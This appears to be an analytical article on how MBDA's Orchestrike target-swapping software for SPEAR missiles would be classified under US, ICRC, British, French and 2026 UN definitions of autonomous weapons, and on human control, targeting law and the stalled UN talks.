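If a pilot has to approve each change, a missile keeps its original target until the pilot agrees to a new one. If the pilot has a veto, the missile changes target unless the pilot stops it. If planners fix the targets, the area and perhaps a time window before launch, nobody has to act during the flight.

Pilot approval, a pilot veto and permission given before launch differ most when the radio fails. Suppose the missile heading for the most important target is then shot down. If the pilot must approve a replacement, the target is not attacked. If the pilot has only a veto, another missile takes over and the pilot cannot object. If planners allowed the change before launch, another missile takes over as they intended. Requiring approval therefore loses the benefit of Orchestrike when jamming is heaviest, which gives air forces a reason to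 accept weaker human control.

MBDA's statements are most consistent with planners setting limits before launch and the pilot being able to intervene while the link works. SPEAR's existing abort function would make such intervention possible. MBDA could also leave the choice to its customers. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes such an arrangement for the SPICE-250, a glide bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. The pilot assigns a target to each bomb, and Rafael lets users decide, through their rules of engagement, whether a bomb that cannot find its target may attack another.

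### Official definitions

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which Sari still cited in August 2026, defines a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" once activated. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator's ability to veto an attack does not make a weapon semi-autonomous, because the weapon can still attack if the operator does nothing.

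The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention. In 2015 it counted searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as parts of selection. In a 2021 position paper, it added that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target.

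British policy is looser. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be either real-time supervision or limits set in advance, so Orchestrike could comply without a pilot approving each change. According to Sari, Britain argued in 2018 that a weapon that detects targets matching an operator's parameters does not necessarily select them. On that view, even a missile that finds its own targets might not be autonomous. Britain has since moved closer to the American position. In 2023 it joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles that defined autonomous weapons much as the directive does.

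France focuses on who controls the mission. In 2021 its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, meaning weapons that could change their mission or their own rules without a person's approval. It accepted weapons to which a commander delegates identifying or engaging targets within set limits. Orchestrike, as MBDA described it in 2024, would probably be acceptable under this distinction.

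The newest definition, from September 2026, comes from a group of government experts working under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a person operating it and in a way that results in loss of life. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Sari, quotes the wording.

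A further clause excludes attacks in which people determine the specific target or group of targets. Shortly before the experts adopted the text, the chair explained that the group must be one the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if they choose only a category and the system decides which objects to attack. The chair's explanation is recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript.

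### Three cases

In the simplest case, the missiles swap fixed targets. A planner approves four particular radars, and the missiles change only which one each of them attacks. A person has already selected all four targets, so under the American directive this would be a semi-autonomous weapon. The UN text would probably also exclude it from the definition of an autonomous weapon, as long as the planner approved those four radars and not "any radar in this valley".

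A moving target is harder to find. At an assumed 250 metres per second, a SPEAR takes 400 seconds to fly 100 kilometres, and in that time a truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour covers about 4.4 kilometres. If an aircraft keeps updating the truck's position and the last update arrives 20 seconds before impact, the truck can move only about 220 metres further, so the seeker has a small area to search. Without any updates, the missile may have to search several square kilometres, which could contain other trucks.

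The classification depends on whether the seeker looks for the particular vehicle the pilot chose or accepts any vehicle that matches. Sari treats homing on a preselected target as ordinary missile guidance, but notes that a homing missile moves towards autonomy if its seeker may accept any member of a class across a search area. This distinction can be hard to apply with radar images, because two trucks of the same model look very similar. A missile meant to hit one truck may therefore attack the first matching truck it finds.

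The last case is a target that nobody knew about at launch. If a missile detects a new launcher, sends its position to the pilot and waits, the pilot selects the target. The software then resembles a decision-support system, which informs a human choice without making it. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that an earlier UN draft did not cover such systems. But some governments in the UN talks worried that a weapon could fall outside the definition because a person rubber-stamps the machine's proposals. A pilot with only seconds to respond might do little more than approve the missile's proposal.

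If the missile attacks the new launcher by itself, it resembles the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches one in its library. Sari counts the Harpy as selecting its own targets, even though people chose the kinds of radar beforehand.

No government has publicly classified Orchestrike, so the entries below are inferences from the wording of each definition.

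| Case | US Directive 3000.09 | ICRC definition | UN text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap between specific targets people approved | Semi-autonomous | Probably not autonomous | Probably excluded |
| Seeker finds the particular vehicle a pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Probably not autonomous | Probably excluded |
| Seeker accepts any matching vehicle in an area | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered |
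| New target, attack only after the pilot selects it | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Probably excluded |
| New target, automatic attack | Autonomous | Autonomous | Covered |

The definitions differ most over software that could attack new targets but has that function switched off. The American category of semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the weapon is intended to attack, so switching the function off might be enough to keep a missile in that category. The UN chair said that capability matters, not the purpose of the design. The exclusion for targets chosen by people could still apply, but perhaps only on missions where people had chosen the targets, so the text might cover a missile on one raid and not on another.

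### Is it enough that people choose the targets?

MBDA says that keeping Orchestrike within the operator's limits ensures "legal and ethical utilisation at all times". The argument is presumably that people still control what the missiles may attack, because they choose every target and the software changes only which missile attacks which one.

This is a good argument for swaps, but it depends on the list still being correct when the missiles arrive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Many of SPEAR's intended targets would qualify, but a building used as a headquarters would not. Civilians could also be near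 a radar when it is struck.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Britain and France, already requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. Sari argues that this duty applies to the specific object under attack and continues until the attack begins. The British military manual, for example, requires constant review of target lists and warns that a headquarters can stop being a lawful target once the unit moves away.

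An ordinary missile would have the same problem. If four missiles are already flying towards four targets, a swap does not make the information about any of those targets older. A missile that can pass on a warning that civilians have arrived may even help. But after a swap, the replacement missile may arrive later or from another direction, so an overshoot could land somewhere the planners had not considered. And if a communication failure sends two missiles to the same target, an estimate of civilian harm based on one warhead no longer holds.

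Planners could deal with much of this before take-off. Four missiles and four targets make 16 possible pairings, and a planner could rule out those with an unacceptable approach or arrival time. Eight of each make 64, which is more work but still manageable with software. MBDA has not said whether its planning tools allow this. The French manual, however, calls for positive identification during target analysis and again before any engagement. If France treated a late swap as a new engagement, a list of pairings approved before take-off might not be enough.

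The 20-second figure is a stronger objection to relying on a veto than to setting limits in advance. To veto a swap, a pilot has to notice it, understand it and send an order that reaches the missile in time. A pilot who is also avoiding enemy missiles might not manage this once, let alone for several missiles at the same time. Supporters can reasonably reply that no veto is necessary if planners have already approved every permitted pairing. But MBDA should then describe the control as limits set in advance, because "human in the loop" suggests that someone will make a decision at the time of the swap.

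Jamming could remove the veto altogether. Air forces would have to decide whether the missiles should then keep their last approved targets, swap targets within the approved list or abandon the attack. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the same UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, called for timely deactivation "and/or" mechanisms such as self-destruction. A missile without a working radio could arguably satisfy this by destroying itself when it left its permitted area. That would not protect civilians who had arrived near a target inside the area.

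If Orchestrike uses a neural network to choose swaps, it might make some that its designers did not expect. Engineers could add a simple rule after the network that rejects any target not on the approved list. The network could still choose badly among approved targets, but could not add one. This works better for targets than for routes, because an unexpected detour could take a missile over a town. The December 2025 draft also said that a weapon should not significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. A network that stops learning before launch would fit that provision more easily than one that keeps adapting.

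Under the draft, responsibility for mistakes stays with people and states and cannot pass to machines. Investigators would want to know what each missile detected and why it changed course. But each missile destroys itself on impact, so it would have to transmit this evidence by radio beforehand. Jamming could cut the pilot's link to the missiles and block much of the evidence at the same time. If the missiles had fixed assignments, investigators would at least know which target each one was supposed to hit.

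These objections show that MBDA's limits cannot ensure lawful use by themselves, because it also depends on how recently someone checked the targets and what the missiles do when they lose contact. None of the objections shows that swaps between approved targets are unlawful, and several also apply to ordinary fire-and-forget missiles.

### Brimstone and the wider debate

Neither Sari nor the campaigners quoted below use Orchestrike as an example, so their arguments apply to it only by analogy. MBDA's older Brimstone missile is more established in the debate. The original version could find armoured vehicles by itself using radar, and crews could confine the search to a chosen area. This was closer to an autonomous weapon than swapping among approved targets is, although nobody marketed it as AI. British rules for operations in Afghanistan required a person to identify the target, so MBDA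 added a laser seeker that let someone mark the target.

The New York Times article *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014) used Brimstone as an example of weapons that could hunt without oversight. It also said that Brimstones communicated with one another and shared targets, which is hard to reconcile with the Dstl scientist's statement in 2021 that British missiles could not yet communicate with each other. The criticism of Brimstone's search mode does not depend on that claim. The missile's history also shows that an air force's rules can limit a weapon to less autonomy than its technology allows. An air force could restrict Orchestrike in the same way, but such rules are often secret.

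### The UN talks after November 2026

The UN experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the chair later told a UN meeting (United Nations, 2026). AFP (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to it. The report was not a treaty, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found it a sufficient basis for negotiating one, although it left out some of the progress made in the talks.

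Türkiye accepted the report with reservations that would suit a system like Orchestrike. It said the text did not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

The convention's review conference in November did not start treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had supported a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and on 21 November the countries agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block the result.

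Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the outcome a "damp squib" that threatened human control. Løvold, who also favours binding rules, concluded that governments serious about such rules would have to pursue them elsewhere.

If the September text became binding in its present form, it would cover missiles that chose new targets for themselves, but probably not swaps between targets people had specifically chosen. It might also apply to more than the missile. Sari points out in EJIL: Talk! that the text describes a combination of components "operating together", which could include sensors that only sometimes contribute to an attack. If a remote carrier found a target for a SPEAR, lawyers might have to treat both as parts of one weapon system.

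Britain would have to examine Orchestrike even without a new treaty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to review whether using a new weapon would break international law. Reviewers would need to establish what the missiles do after losing contact with the pilot and whether they can attack anything outside the approved list. Britain does not normally publish its weapon reviews, so the findings may remain secret even after SPEAR enters service.
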